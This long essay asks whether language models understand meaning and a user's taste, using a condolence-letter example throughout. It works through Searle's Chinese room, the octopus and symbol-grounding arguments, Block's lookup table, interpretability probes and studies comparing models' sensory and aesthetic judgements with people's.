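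A network that uses 100 billion weights for every token needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one. Doing one operation per second without sleep, the man in Searle's room would take more than 6,000 years. Pinker thinks that slowing a process down this much misleads us about what it is. He borrows a comparison from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, in which someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. Maudlin replies that slowness doesn't rule out thought. According to the encyclopedia, meeting aliens who think a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we understand nothing. The slowness therefore doesn't refute Searle, but it makes it harder to be confident about what would or would not be happening in the room, and his argument relies on that confidence.

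Asking a model whether it understands doesn't help, because preference tuning could teach it to give either answer. When the encyclopedia's author asked ChatGPT in 2024, it first replied that it understood English words, then agreed that Searle's argument applied to systems like itself.

### The dictionary and the octopus

Searle argued that symbols are not enough for meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads", as *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes him. This is the symbol grounding problem. Harnad compared it to learning Chinese from nothing but a Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

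*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad criticised only systems built from explicit symbols, while Searle's argument also covers neural networks, and that Harnad, unlike Searle, thought the problem could be solved. His solution was to combine symbols with a network that links them to the senses. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, argues that once a learner can pick out what enough words refer to, it can learn the others from definitions, without linking each one to the senses. For example, someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a book. A system trained only on text has no grounded words to start from, which may matter most for taste words like "warm".

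Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, turned this into an argument about language models. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use it to convey. Understanding means recovering i from e, so understanding a request means working out what the speaker wants. They argue that a system trained only on form is given expressions but no intents, so it cannot learn how the two are related.

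Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. An octopus taps the undersea cable. It knows no English but is excellent at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" without knowing what a coconut or a rope is, and A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear attacks and A begs for advice on making a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer.

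Searle assumes that the program answers perfectly. Bender and Koller predict that the answers will eventually go wrong, which makes their claim easier to test. It looked right in 2020, when they asked GPT-2, an early language model, how to fend off a bear with sticks and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give sensible advice in such cases. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment had only overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model has learned from many descriptions of bears, sticks and injuries.

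A defender could say that the octopus argument doesn't apply to today's assistants, because it concerns systems trained only to predict text, and developers now also use images and people's ratings. Ratings carry some information about whether an answer gave people what they wanted, which is the intent side of the relation. Schüle doubts that this matters much, because he thinks preference tuning controls what a model writes without greatly changing how it represents language, though he notes that others disagree. If he is right, predicting text took models much further than the octopus story suggests; otherwise, they have had some of the grounding that the octopus lacked. Either way, the story gives a user little reason to expect her assistant to fail.

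The assistant's words might still mean nothing to it. But someone who says so after the assistant has passed the test is now relying on Searle's Chinese room argument rather than the octopus argument.

### Meaning from a word's place among other words

The most direct reply to both arguments is that connections between symbols, like those in a dictionary, can give the symbols meaning. According to conceptual role semantics, a state of a system gets its meaning from its connections to the system's other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a computer state that represents "kiwi" because of its links to "bird" and "flightless", where "flightless" is linked to negation and to the ability to fly. Piantadosi and Hill argued in 2022 that language models capture important aspects of meaning in this way.

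The view is attractive for words like "although" and "debt", since nobody learns them by being shown an example. It also explains how a person who has never seen a kiwi can know a good deal about kiwis. A language model learns from far more than definitions, because its training text includes examples of people using words to argue, explain and complain.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the human network of concepts is itself grounded in perception, action and social norms, and that models learn "shadows of meaningful human language use" from text. This is persuasive for a word like "rope", because part of knowing the word is being able to recognise a rope, and a model trained only on text has never had to do that. But the model has still learned part of the word's role, though not all of it. If a word's meaning depends on its role, this suggests that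 the model partly understands the word, whereas Searle needs it to have no understanding at all.

A related tradition, which goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, explains meaning by how people use words. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) argues roughly that this tradition favours language models, because they use words so well, and opposes critics who call them "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only recombine linguistic forms. But *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes philosophers who draw the opposite lesson from the tradition. Mallory uses Wittgenstein's ideas to explain how a model can be linguistically coherent without understanding as people do. Bottazzi and colleagues think the models' fluency leads us to mistake statistical regularity for the constancy that human communication needs.

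They may be relying on different senses of "use". An assistant that writes "I'll avoid that phrase from now on" has used the sentence correctly in the sense that it fits the conversation. But when a person says this, she also commits herself to avoiding the phrase, and others will complain if she doesn't. By that standard, whether the assistant has used the sentence properly depends partly on whether it avoids the phrase in the next letter it writes.

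### Two worlds with the same statistics

In *Large Language Models Understanding*, Nissani (2025) offers what he calls a semi-formal proof that no pattern among words could be enough for understanding. In the proof, a speaker has a set of concepts K, a vocabulary W and a mapping L that pairs each concept with a word. When people talk, some words follow a given context more often than others, and a table P records these probabilities. A language model receives W and learns P, but it never learns K or L.

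Now imagine a second community in a world so different that it shares no concepts with the first, but with the same number of words and the same table P. Since the choice of sounds is arbitrary, it could even use the same words. Training on either community's text would produce the same model, so nothing inside the model could determine whether a word stands for something in the first world or the second. Nissani concludes that the model's words are detached from any meaning.

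He is clearly right about a tiny language. Suppose a text consists of three unknown words that always recur in the same order. They might name the red, green and amber of a traffic light, or breakfast, lunch and dinner. But if the text also records that people sometimes skip the first and go straight to the second, the traffic light interpretation fits poorly. Each further regularity rules out more alternatives.

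Nissani's argument needs an alternative that fits every regularity in a whole language. He relies on the maxim that "what exists, is possible" to argue that, since one community has the table P, another might have it too. But the maxim shows only that P is possible, not that it could arise in a world with completely different concepts. This is far from obvious for a language that can describe numbers, shapes, causes and family quarrels. He also leaves out synonyms and words with several meanings, but that simplification weakens his argument less.

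Even if such a world is possible, the argument depends on the assumption that meaning must come from inside the model. Searle makes the same assumption when he imagines the man in the room deciding that the symbols stand for chess moves, while an onlooker reads them as stock-market predictions. On causal theories of meaning, what a state is about depends on what it is connected to and how it arose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a photograph of Turing is still a photograph of Turing even if the person looking at it thinks it shows someone else. A model's word "rope" likewise traces back to people who handled ropes, not to the inhabitants of Nissani's second world. Philosophers can dispute whether such a second-hand link is enough, but people depend on similar links for most of what they know only from reading.

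### A letter from the room

Suppose the user with the condolence letter writes in Chinese, and the room is her assistant. She asks for plain, warm prose, but the first draft includes a phrase like "in this time of profound sorrow", and she crosses it out. The rulebook tells the man to copy certain marks onto a card and consult it whenever she writes again. Her next letter contains neither that phrase nor others like it. The card is a user model, but the man cannot read it. He doesn't know that she has a neighbour, or that he is producing a letter.

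If Searle's argument succeeds, running the program gives the room no semantic understanding of what she wants. The argument applies to wants as well as to stories about hamburgers, because Searle counts desires among the mental states that are about something. Her wish is about the letter, but the marks on the card are about her wish only to someone who can read them.

If the Chinese room argument is right, no test could show that a program understands merely by running. Harder requests would produce more good answers, but good answers are already a premise of the argument. Opening up the program would reveal more rules, which the man in the room could also follow. A study of the hardware might conceivably find that it had the same causal powers as a brain, but the understanding would then come from the hardware. The argument puts the odds that running a program is enough for understanding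 at zero, and multiplying them by any likelihood ratio leaves them there.

A letter from a simulated writer is a real letter that the user can post, whereas a simulated rainstorm gets no one wet. Searle never claims that the room's answers would be worse than a Chinese speaker's, so his argument doesn't imply that the room would misjudge the user's taste or fail to predict which draft she will choose. He also says he has no objection to weak AI, which claims only that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind.

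A second room could have a rulebook that says nothing about cards and puts "profound sorrow" into every letter of condolence. Searle's argument leads to the same conclusion about both rooms, because both merely run programs. Yet only the first room has any functional understanding of the user's taste, and she would care a great deal about that difference.

If the Chinese room argument succeeds, the user's words mean nothing to the program, and she may reasonably mind that when she is writing about a death. But the argument doesn't settle whether the program can use what she has told it. She would have to compare the two rooms' letters or read their rulebooks to find out which room she is dealing with.

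## Does it matter how a model produces its answers?

Examining how a model produces its answers is worthwhile only if two systems can give equally good answers in importantly different ways. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine to show that they can. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, regardless of how the system produces its replies. He did not argue, as Searle did, that no program could understand merely by running.

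### Aunt Bertha on tape

Block starts with the enormous but finite set of strings of sentences that someone could type within an hour. A large team of programmers picks out the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and records them all on tape. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might choose the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. When the interrogator responds, the machine finds the strings that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It repeats this until the hour is up.

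Block describes a machine that can reply sensibly to anything an interrogator might type, yet he says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. People take the man for a genius until they learn how he does it.

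Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. He rules out only some ways of producing sensible replies, such as looking them all up, and doesn't require the processing to be like ours. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently.

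Such a machine could also help the user with the condolence letter. Its tape would hold a letter, prepared by a perceptive writer, for everything she might type, including every possible correction to a draft. The letters would suit her because somebody had already thought about a user exactly like her.

### Why nobody could build it

Block considers the objection that his machine is impossibly large. He borrows an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, assumes arbitrarily that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. The number of possible strings is then

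(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰.

Block also describes a smaller design, a branching tree that stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types half of the 100 sentences, with 10¹⁵ possibilities for each, the tree still needs (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. By the interrogator's sixth sentence, it already needs (10¹⁵)⁶ = 10⁹⁰ branches, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10⁸⁰).

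Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample can refute a definition. If someone defines a square as a shape with four equal sides, the possibility of a rhombus with no right angles refutes the definition, even if nobody has drawn one.

The lookup-table objection counts against defining intelligence as passing the Turing test, but passing could still be good evidence of intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, describes a reply by Copeland and Proudfoot, who think Turing meant only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the game thinks. No such table can actually exist. A rival explanation weakens evidence only if it has some chance of being true, and an assistant has no realistic chance of being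 a lookup tree with 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

McDermott doubts that the table must be unintelligent. Suppose cognitive scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind, and an automatic procedure computed and stored its replies to every possible conversation. This would be an extreme case of a common programming practice, computing answers in advance to speed up software. No person would have written the replies, including Aunt Bertha's puns. McDermott argues that if we credit the original program with a mind, we can't simply dismiss the idea that the table has one too.

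McDermott's example shows that a lookup table's replies need not come from clever programmers. But Block had already said that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because looking up replies is such elementary processing. The example may be more naturally read as showing that any understanding occurred while the procedure filled in the table.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's argument for another reason. It holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing, shows its lack of intelligence. If so, a good enough behavioural test would reveal that lack. But it is hard to see how an hour's conversation could do so, because Block stipulates that the tape has a sensible reply to everything.

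### What a small system has to do

A language model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. That is too small to store a reply to every possible conversation, so the model must reuse the same machinery for many of them. McDermott mentions a proposal by Dowe and Hajek to add a requirement to the Turing test that the program be of reasonable size, which would force it to compress information about the world.

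*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* turns the idea into a measure. A table of the products of single digits has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits. A table for a hundred numbers by a hundred numbers has 10,000 entries and takes about 70,000 bits. But adding roughly 100 bits of rules for carrying to the small table gives a method that can multiply numbers of any length. The paper defines the intelligence density of a system as

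I = log N / C,

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the length of its full description. A system memorises if C has to grow along with N. It "knows" a domain if N grows without limit while C stays the same. By this measure, the finite rulebook in Searle's room must know arithmetic, since it cannot list the answers to endlessly many sums.

This argument is sound for a room that must answer every sum, but Block's interrogator has only an hour and can type only a finite number of sums. Aunt Bertha could also reply to a long multiplication by saying she would need a calculator. So the size of Block's table is what rules it out in practice. The paper also makes this point, noting that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ conversations of just 100 words.

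A system of feasible size that converses well must therefore generalise, but generalising is not the same as understanding. The chatbot ELIZA took about two hundred lines of code and had a reply to anything. It generalised over keywords, so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could pick out "father" and ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. ELIZA rarely fooled people for long, so a system that does much better must use richer patterns, but those could still be the wrong ones for a given purpose.

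The 2026 paper accepts much of this. Its measure doesn't include whether the outputs are correct, and it leaves the question of understanding to later work. It also says that what counts as correct in matters of taste depends on who is judging. An assistant could therefore generalise about condolence letters without learning anything about a particular user. Researchers have to examine a model's internal workings to find out which patterns it has learned.

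### Probes and interventions

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations differ from text to text. Researchers can record the activations and change them while the model is running.

A probe is a small separate program that tries to read some property of a text from the activations. To build a probe for formality, for example, researchers run formal and informal texts through the model and record the activations at one layer. They label each recording, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and test it on texts it has not seen. Beckmann and Queloz explain the simplest kind, a linear probe, which computes the score

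w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations and training sets w and b. A positive score means that the property is present. Real layers have thousands of activations, but suppose there were two, with x = (3, 2), w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The score would be 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 − 1 = 3, so the probe would classify the text as formal.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model might not use it. To check, researchers run the model on the same text, change the activations partway through and let the model finish. In the example, subtracting w from x gives (1, 3), and the score falls to −2, which counts as informal. If the model writes a more casual reply, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, the model probably uses the information the probe found.

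Probes also need a control. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) argues that a probe's score means little until we know how well a simple program could do with the text alone. If all the formal texts began with "Dear Sir", a probe could score highly by detecting those two words. Garg calls the simple program's score the floor, and only a score above it suggests that the model has worked something out.

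### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a matter of grasping connections, and they sort the evidence from inside models into three levels.

In one account, the lowest level of understanding is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. For example, researchers found a "feature" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a direction in the model's activations, that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features out of a very large set. The feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it reached full strength only for this bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that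 it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes. Researchers still debate how reliably sparse autoencoders find the features a model really uses.

The second level, state-of-the-world understanding, involves connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of changes. The best-known evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without seeing a board or the rules. Each move can flip several of the opponent's discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds which square. The researchers withheld from training every game that followed one opening, about a quarter of the possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in them. Probes could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations. When the researchers changed the model's internal record of a disc, it chose moves that were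 legal only on the altered board.

Garg's control supports part of this. A linear probe that labels each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent is 99% accurate, while a simple program that records who placed each disc but ignores the flips is 81% accurate. If the labels are black and white instead, the linear probe's accuracy is only 74%, below the simple program's 80%. The model tracks the flips, but researchers who used a linear probe to look only for black and white discs would have missed this.

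The third level, principled understanding, is the grasp of a rule that unites many facts. Researchers trained a one-layer network to add numbers that wrap around after 112, much as hours wrap around on a clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which wraps around to 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums shot up to nearly 100%. It had learned to treat each number as an angle and to combine angles using formulas such as

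cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Angles wrap around by themselves, so the network got the remainder for free.

This network started out much like Block's table and later learned a method for working out the sums. It scored close to 100% on the training examples both before and after the change, so the difference showed only in its answers to new sums. For functional understanding, how a system produces its answers matters because it determines what the system will do in cases nobody has tried yet.

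### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz warn that these findings show what models can do, not how they usually work. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel and vary greatly in quality. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the answer at around 92 while others work out its final digit, and together they produce 95. Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when rules of thumb that take less computation are good enough.

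A worse mechanism can also override a good one. Researchers found a circuit (a group of components that together carry out one computation) that correctly checks the logic of simple arguments. But other mechanisms respond to whether the content sounds plausible, and their effect can outweigh the circuit's. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd.

The same could happen with a user's taste. A model might have an internal record that she dislikes stock phrases, but also a strong habit of opening condolence letters with one, learned from thousands of examples. It might follow the record when she asks for a work email and the habit when she writes about a death. A model could also seem to attend to her taste through a cruder mechanism, without any record of what she likes. Language models have circuits that find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy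 what came after it. Such a circuit could make a letter sound like her by repeating phrases from her messages.

Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people rely on shortcuts too, but think people have a distinctive ability to notice a shortcut and override it in favour of a simpler, more general explanation. They conclude that some of the mechanisms in models deserve to be called understanding, but that we shouldn't trust models as we would trust a person who gave the same answers. That seems right, and it fits the idea that a model can understand one thing a user wants and miss another.

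They also distinguish crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which means discovering a new principle while dealing with a new problem. The addition circuit is crystallised. A new user's taste was not in the training examples, so the model has to work it out from what she writes. Othello-GPT comes closer to this because it updates its record as a game goes on, but it had already learned in training that there were 64 squares to track, whereas nobody can list in advance everything a reader might care about in a letter.

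### What models record about their users

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for user models directly by training probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. Garg reports that the probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but found that a program that only counted short snippets of text in the conversations was 92% to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the wording alone was usually enough to identify them. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user.

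*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), a study of how stereotypes affect the way models tailor their answers, trained similar probes on messages in which users introduced themselves. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such probes work in ordinary conversation. On Llama 3.1, a probe trained on explicit cues about the user scored 0.99 out of 1 on messages containing such cues, but only 0.43 on natural conversations. The information a model encodes when users describe themselves may therefore differ from what it infers about them in ordinary conversation.

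Holmov and colleagues developed a different method. They gave a model a conversation, mostly real chats and prompts written to get around safety rules, and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user. They recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then trained one map that squeezed the model's activations into 128 numbers, and another that inserted those numbers into a second copy of the model. The second copy got the questions but never saw the conversation. Training minimised

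D(b ‖ b̂),

a measure of the difference between the first copy's probabilities b and the second copy's b̂, which is zero when they are identical. If the second copy gives the same answers, the 128 numbers must contain the model's picture of the user.

The researchers could also change that picture. They calculated the average difference between, say, users the model took to be men and users it took to be women, and added it to the activations. In Llama 3.1, such edits flipped 78% of the model's answers about the targeted attribute. Applying the same procedure to the raw activations flipped 21%, and random changes of the same size flipped 13%. The edits also affected other tasks. In the paper's examples, the same request led to a different film recommendation or a different hero in a story, and a model edited to treat the user as having a low income suggested cheaper travel.

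These examples are only illustrations, but the percentages come from 4,300 trials per model. In Llama, the edits also flipped 37% of answers about attributes the researchers had not meant to change, so editing one attribute seems to replace the user with a somewhat different person. The advantage over raw activations was smaller but still present in the two other models tested.

A model's activations may also contain information about a user that doesn't affect its answers. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examined requests signed with men's or women's names. A probe could identify the gender of the name from the activations with 72% accuracy, but the names had no effect on the model's answers. Wording associated with men or women did affect the answers. Probes could identify this wording with over 97% accuracy, and it was easiest to read at the same layer as the gender of the name.

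### From an attribute to a preference

Evidence from inside a model can distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same words. In the earlier illustration, a perceptive paragraph raised the probability that the model tracks the user's taste from 50% to only 53%. Suppose researchers then find an internal state that seems to record her dislike of stock phrases, and when they erase it, the phrases return to her letters. If this result would occur with 80% of models that track her taste and 20% of models that don't, the probability rises from 53% to about 82%. This assumes that the paragraph and the experiment are independent evidence.

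Existing studies of user models mostly concern attributes like age, gender and income. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) includes an example in which the model infers an attribute from a preference. An invented user mentions liking the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model has to fill in the user's gender in a Wikipedia-style profile. The paper traces which neurons contributed to the answer. The user with the condolence letter needs the model to work out what she would like, and a guess at her gender would help with that only through a stereotype.

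A preference for plain, warm prose is a standard for choosing between drafts. A probe that seems to detect that a user "likes plain prose" might only be picking up the word "plain" from her message, which a simple program of Garg's kind could also find. To grasp her preference, the model would have to connect what it has recorded about her to the features of sentences it has not yet written. It would then avoid "in this time of profound sorrow" even though she had never mentioned that phrase, and it might keep a long, musical sentence of the kind she tends to choose.

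To understand what a user wants, a model would also need an accurate record of her preferences. Holmov and colleagues stress that their method finds how the model represents the user, which may not match who she is. A model could have a clear and stable record that she likes short sentences, and that record could shape every letter it writes for her, even if she finds short sentences cold. Researchers could read and change the record, but they would only learn that it was wrong by seeing which drafts she chooses.

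## Can a model understand taste without senses or a taste of its own?

A model could accurately record that a user likes "plain, warm prose" without having felt warmth or enjoyed a sentence. Many people suspect that such a system can only repeat what others have said about taste. They might think so about words for sensations, such as "bitter", and about critics' words, such as "overwrought". Philosophers were arguing about critics' words long before language models existed.

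### The man who could not see delicacy

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley distinguished two kinds of remark about art. Anyone with normal eyes and intelligence can see that a painting uses pale colours or has kneeling figures in the foreground, but it takes taste to see that it is serene or lacks balance. Sibley used "taste" to mean an ability to notice such qualities, and he set aside the question of who likes them. His examples of taste words include "delicate", "moving", "trite" and "sentimental", and "overwrought" clearly belongs with them.

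Sibley argued that no list of plainer features can guarantee that a taste word applies. Taste words differ in this way from "square", which must apply to anything with four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" has no strict definition, but it works a little like "square", because someone who can do enough difficult things is undeniably intelligent. A vase, however, can be pale, slim and gently curved and still be insipid rather than delicate, since delicate and insipid things share nearly all their plainer features. The shade that makes one picture delicate may spoil another. Plainer features can only rule a taste word out. For example, a picture that consists of a few pale blue and grey bars cannot be garish.

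Sibley then imagined a man who lacks this sensitivity and wants to hide it. By watching what other people call delicate, the man works out some generalisations and often says the right thing. Sibley insisted that the man is only guessing. A slight change in the object could make his guess wrong, and if someone falsely told him that a thing was delicate and invented reasons, he could not detect the trick. He would have no more reason of his own to choose tasteful objects than a deaf man has to avoid noisy places.

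Sceptics about language models have something like this man in mind. But Sibley's argument is about conditions that someone could state and apply, and a trained network need not rely on any, because it can respond to the exact combination of words in a letter. Sibley also accepted that people learn taste words from examples. His argument therefore leaves open whether a system that learned from many examples could sort new cases as sensitive people do.

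It also suggests testing a model by making small changes to a sentence. "He always brought our bins in when it rained" is a warm sentence for a condolence letter. "He always, always brought our bins in, bless his dear heart" contains the same homely detail, but many readers would find it gushing. A model that had merely learned to associate warmth with homely details would call both sentences warm. If a model consistently got such cases right, Sibley could still reply that it had not *seen* the warmth. He would be denying that the model has felt understanding, which the user does not need in order to get a good letter.

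### Must you see it for yourself?

In 1980 the philosopher Richard Wollheim stated what he called the acquaintance principle, according to which judgements of aesthetic value "must be based on first-hand experience of their objects" and can be passed from one person to another only "within very narrow limits" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony*, 2024). The principle explains why it sounds odd to say that Picasso's *Guernica* is harrowing if you have never seen it, even though it is fine to say that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal because someone told you.

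According to Tooming (2026), how to interpret the principle is highly contentious. If it means that nobody can know a work's merits second-hand, it conflicts with ordinary practice. People spend time and money on films that a friend or a critic has praised, which would be strange if they learned almost nothing from the praise. They also believe that lost works were beautiful because other people said so. Livingston's *On an apparent truism in aesthetics* (2003) raises the possibility that a description, or a surrogate for the work, could be enough for a sound judgement. The philosopher Aaron Meskin thinks testimony about art is less reliable than most testimony, but he blames the witnesses' snobbery and poor education.

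Malcolm Budd objects that to understand the claim that something is beautiful, you need a general grasp of beauty, not experience of that particular thing's beauty. Similarly, you can understand that an unseen object is green without having seen its exact shade. This is a good defence of someone who trusts a critic, but it doesn't obviously help a language model, because the person has seen other green things and a model trained only on text has seen none. This is the symbol grounding problem again, and Budd's objection doesn't solve it.

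A letter is an easier case than a painting because it consists of words, so the model can process the letter itself, whereas it might know *Guernica* only from what people have written about it. Someone could still deny that processing a letter amounts to experiencing it.

More importantly, Wollheim's principle is about judging that a letter *is* warm or beautiful, while an assistant needs to judge whether this user will find it so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even philosophers who reject aesthetic testimony can accept that we learn from others what they think of a work. People often understand tastes they don't share. A man who is bored by opera can know his wife's favourite recordings well enough to choose a new one she will love.

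### Bitter, bright and loud

If a lack of senses limits what a model can know about taste, the limits may show in its judgements about sensations. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar two colours, sounds or flavours were. The models received only written specifications, such as the code computers use for a colour, and three example ratings. The researchers averaged ten model ratings for each pair and compared the results with people's judgements. The table gives the best model's correlation with people, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

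| What the models compared | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Colour | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | 0.42 |

The researchers also measured agreement between two halves of the human sample, which was 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. The best model therefore matched people about as well as people matched each other.

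The high scores for colour are not very impressive, because a colour code states how much red, green and blue a colour contains, and simple arithmetic on those amounts could produce much of the result. The word "quinine", one of the flavours in the taste test, contains no such information about bitterness. To place it correctly, a model has to use what people have written about quinine, and the taste score of 0.54 suggests that such writing contains a fair amount of the information needed, but not all of it. The models may also have encountered the taste data in training, since it came from an older published study. Marjieh and colleagues see a parallel with people blind from birth, who can apparently gain a rich understanding of colour through language.

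Other studies found similarly mixed results. *The language of sounds unheard* (Siedenburg and Saitis, 2023) found that ChatGPT's descriptions of musical sounds only partly matched people's, although it did well on whether a sound was bright or dark and deep or high. In *FoodSense* (2026), models predicted from photographs how people would rate a food's taste, smell, texture and sound. Even a model trained for the task reached a correlation of only 0.37. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) reports that models learned little about sensation and movement from language alone, but did better on emotion.

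Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, report less encouraging results about emotion. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each. People given this task often mention feelings and other inner states. The models mentioned these much less and relied more on word associations. The correlation between the best model's answers and people's was 0.38, compared with an estimated correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models' answers were not reliably closer to people's.

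The same models did far better when the researchers asked them directly to rate nouns on qualities such as colour, taste and touch. The best model came within about 0.1 of the human ceiling, and larger models did better. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant information but that, when generating words freely, they don't draw on it as people do.

An unusual list of associations is not a mistake, and the models in this experiment were not writing for a reader. But if the pattern carried over to prose, a model could correctly judge which of two sentences was warmer and still fail to write the warmer one unprompted.

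### Beauty and the upper abdomen

*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) examined how beauty relates to emotions and bodily sensations. It used data from 511 people in Japan, each of whom had viewed 18 photographs from a set of 347. They rated each photograph's beauty from 1 to 9, picked the three emotions they felt most strongly from a list of 32, and clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something. The researchers then put similar questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were leading models in mid-2025.

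The models' beauty ratings followed people's closely but were too generous. Across the photographs, the relationship between the averages was

models' rating = 0.97 × people's rating + 1.36.

A photograph that people rated 5 would therefore get about 6.2 from the models. The models inflated all their ratings by a similar amount, so the inflation hardly affects which of two photographs they would rate higher.

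Most emotions also showed the same pattern in people and models. Both associated beauty with joy and satisfaction, and ugliness with disgust and disappointment. But unlike people, the models strongly associated beauty with awe and entrancement. People felt more surprise and sympathy at photographs they found less beautiful, whereas the models showed either no such link or the opposite one. Craving had no clear relation to beauty in people, a strong negative one in GPT-4o and a strong positive one in the other two models.

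The models' reports differed most from people's on bodily sensation. People found a photograph more beautiful when they felt more sensation in the upper abdomen, and no other part of the body showed a significant link. Most of the models' reports did not show this link, and they tended to associate beauty with less sensation in the hands and feet.

The obvious explanation is that the models have no abdomen. Abe and colleagues add that people find it hard to put internal sensations into words, so even a vast amount of text may contain little reliable information about them. They also suggest that developers may have trained the difference into the models. One of the principles Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 was to prefer responses that do not imply it has a body. The method could also have contributed to the difference, because people clicked on a picture while the models assigned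 numbers to seven body parts. The study cannot separate these explanations.

Whichever is right, the models came close to people's average beauty ratings but got the bodily side of the experience wrong. So a system apparently doesn't need to know what beauty feels like in the body to judge roughly what people will find beautiful. It might still need that knowledge to write well about the feeling itself. A letter about grief, for example, could fail by mentioning a physical sensation that mourners don't have.

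### Leanings without a life

In *Why We Like Things*, an essay in *Asterisk*, Celine Nguyen (2026) describes how she acquired her taste. At 22 she met a woman who always knew which obscure diner to choose over the fashionable restaurant. Nguyen admired her, wanted to be like her and later fell in love with her. She then worked at a technology start-up whose chief executive encouraged the staff to watch French New Wave films, and where colleagues trusted the senior designers for their taste as much as for their hard work. On this account, the people someone has loved and the places she has worked shape her taste, and nothing in a model's training obviously corresponds to these experiences.

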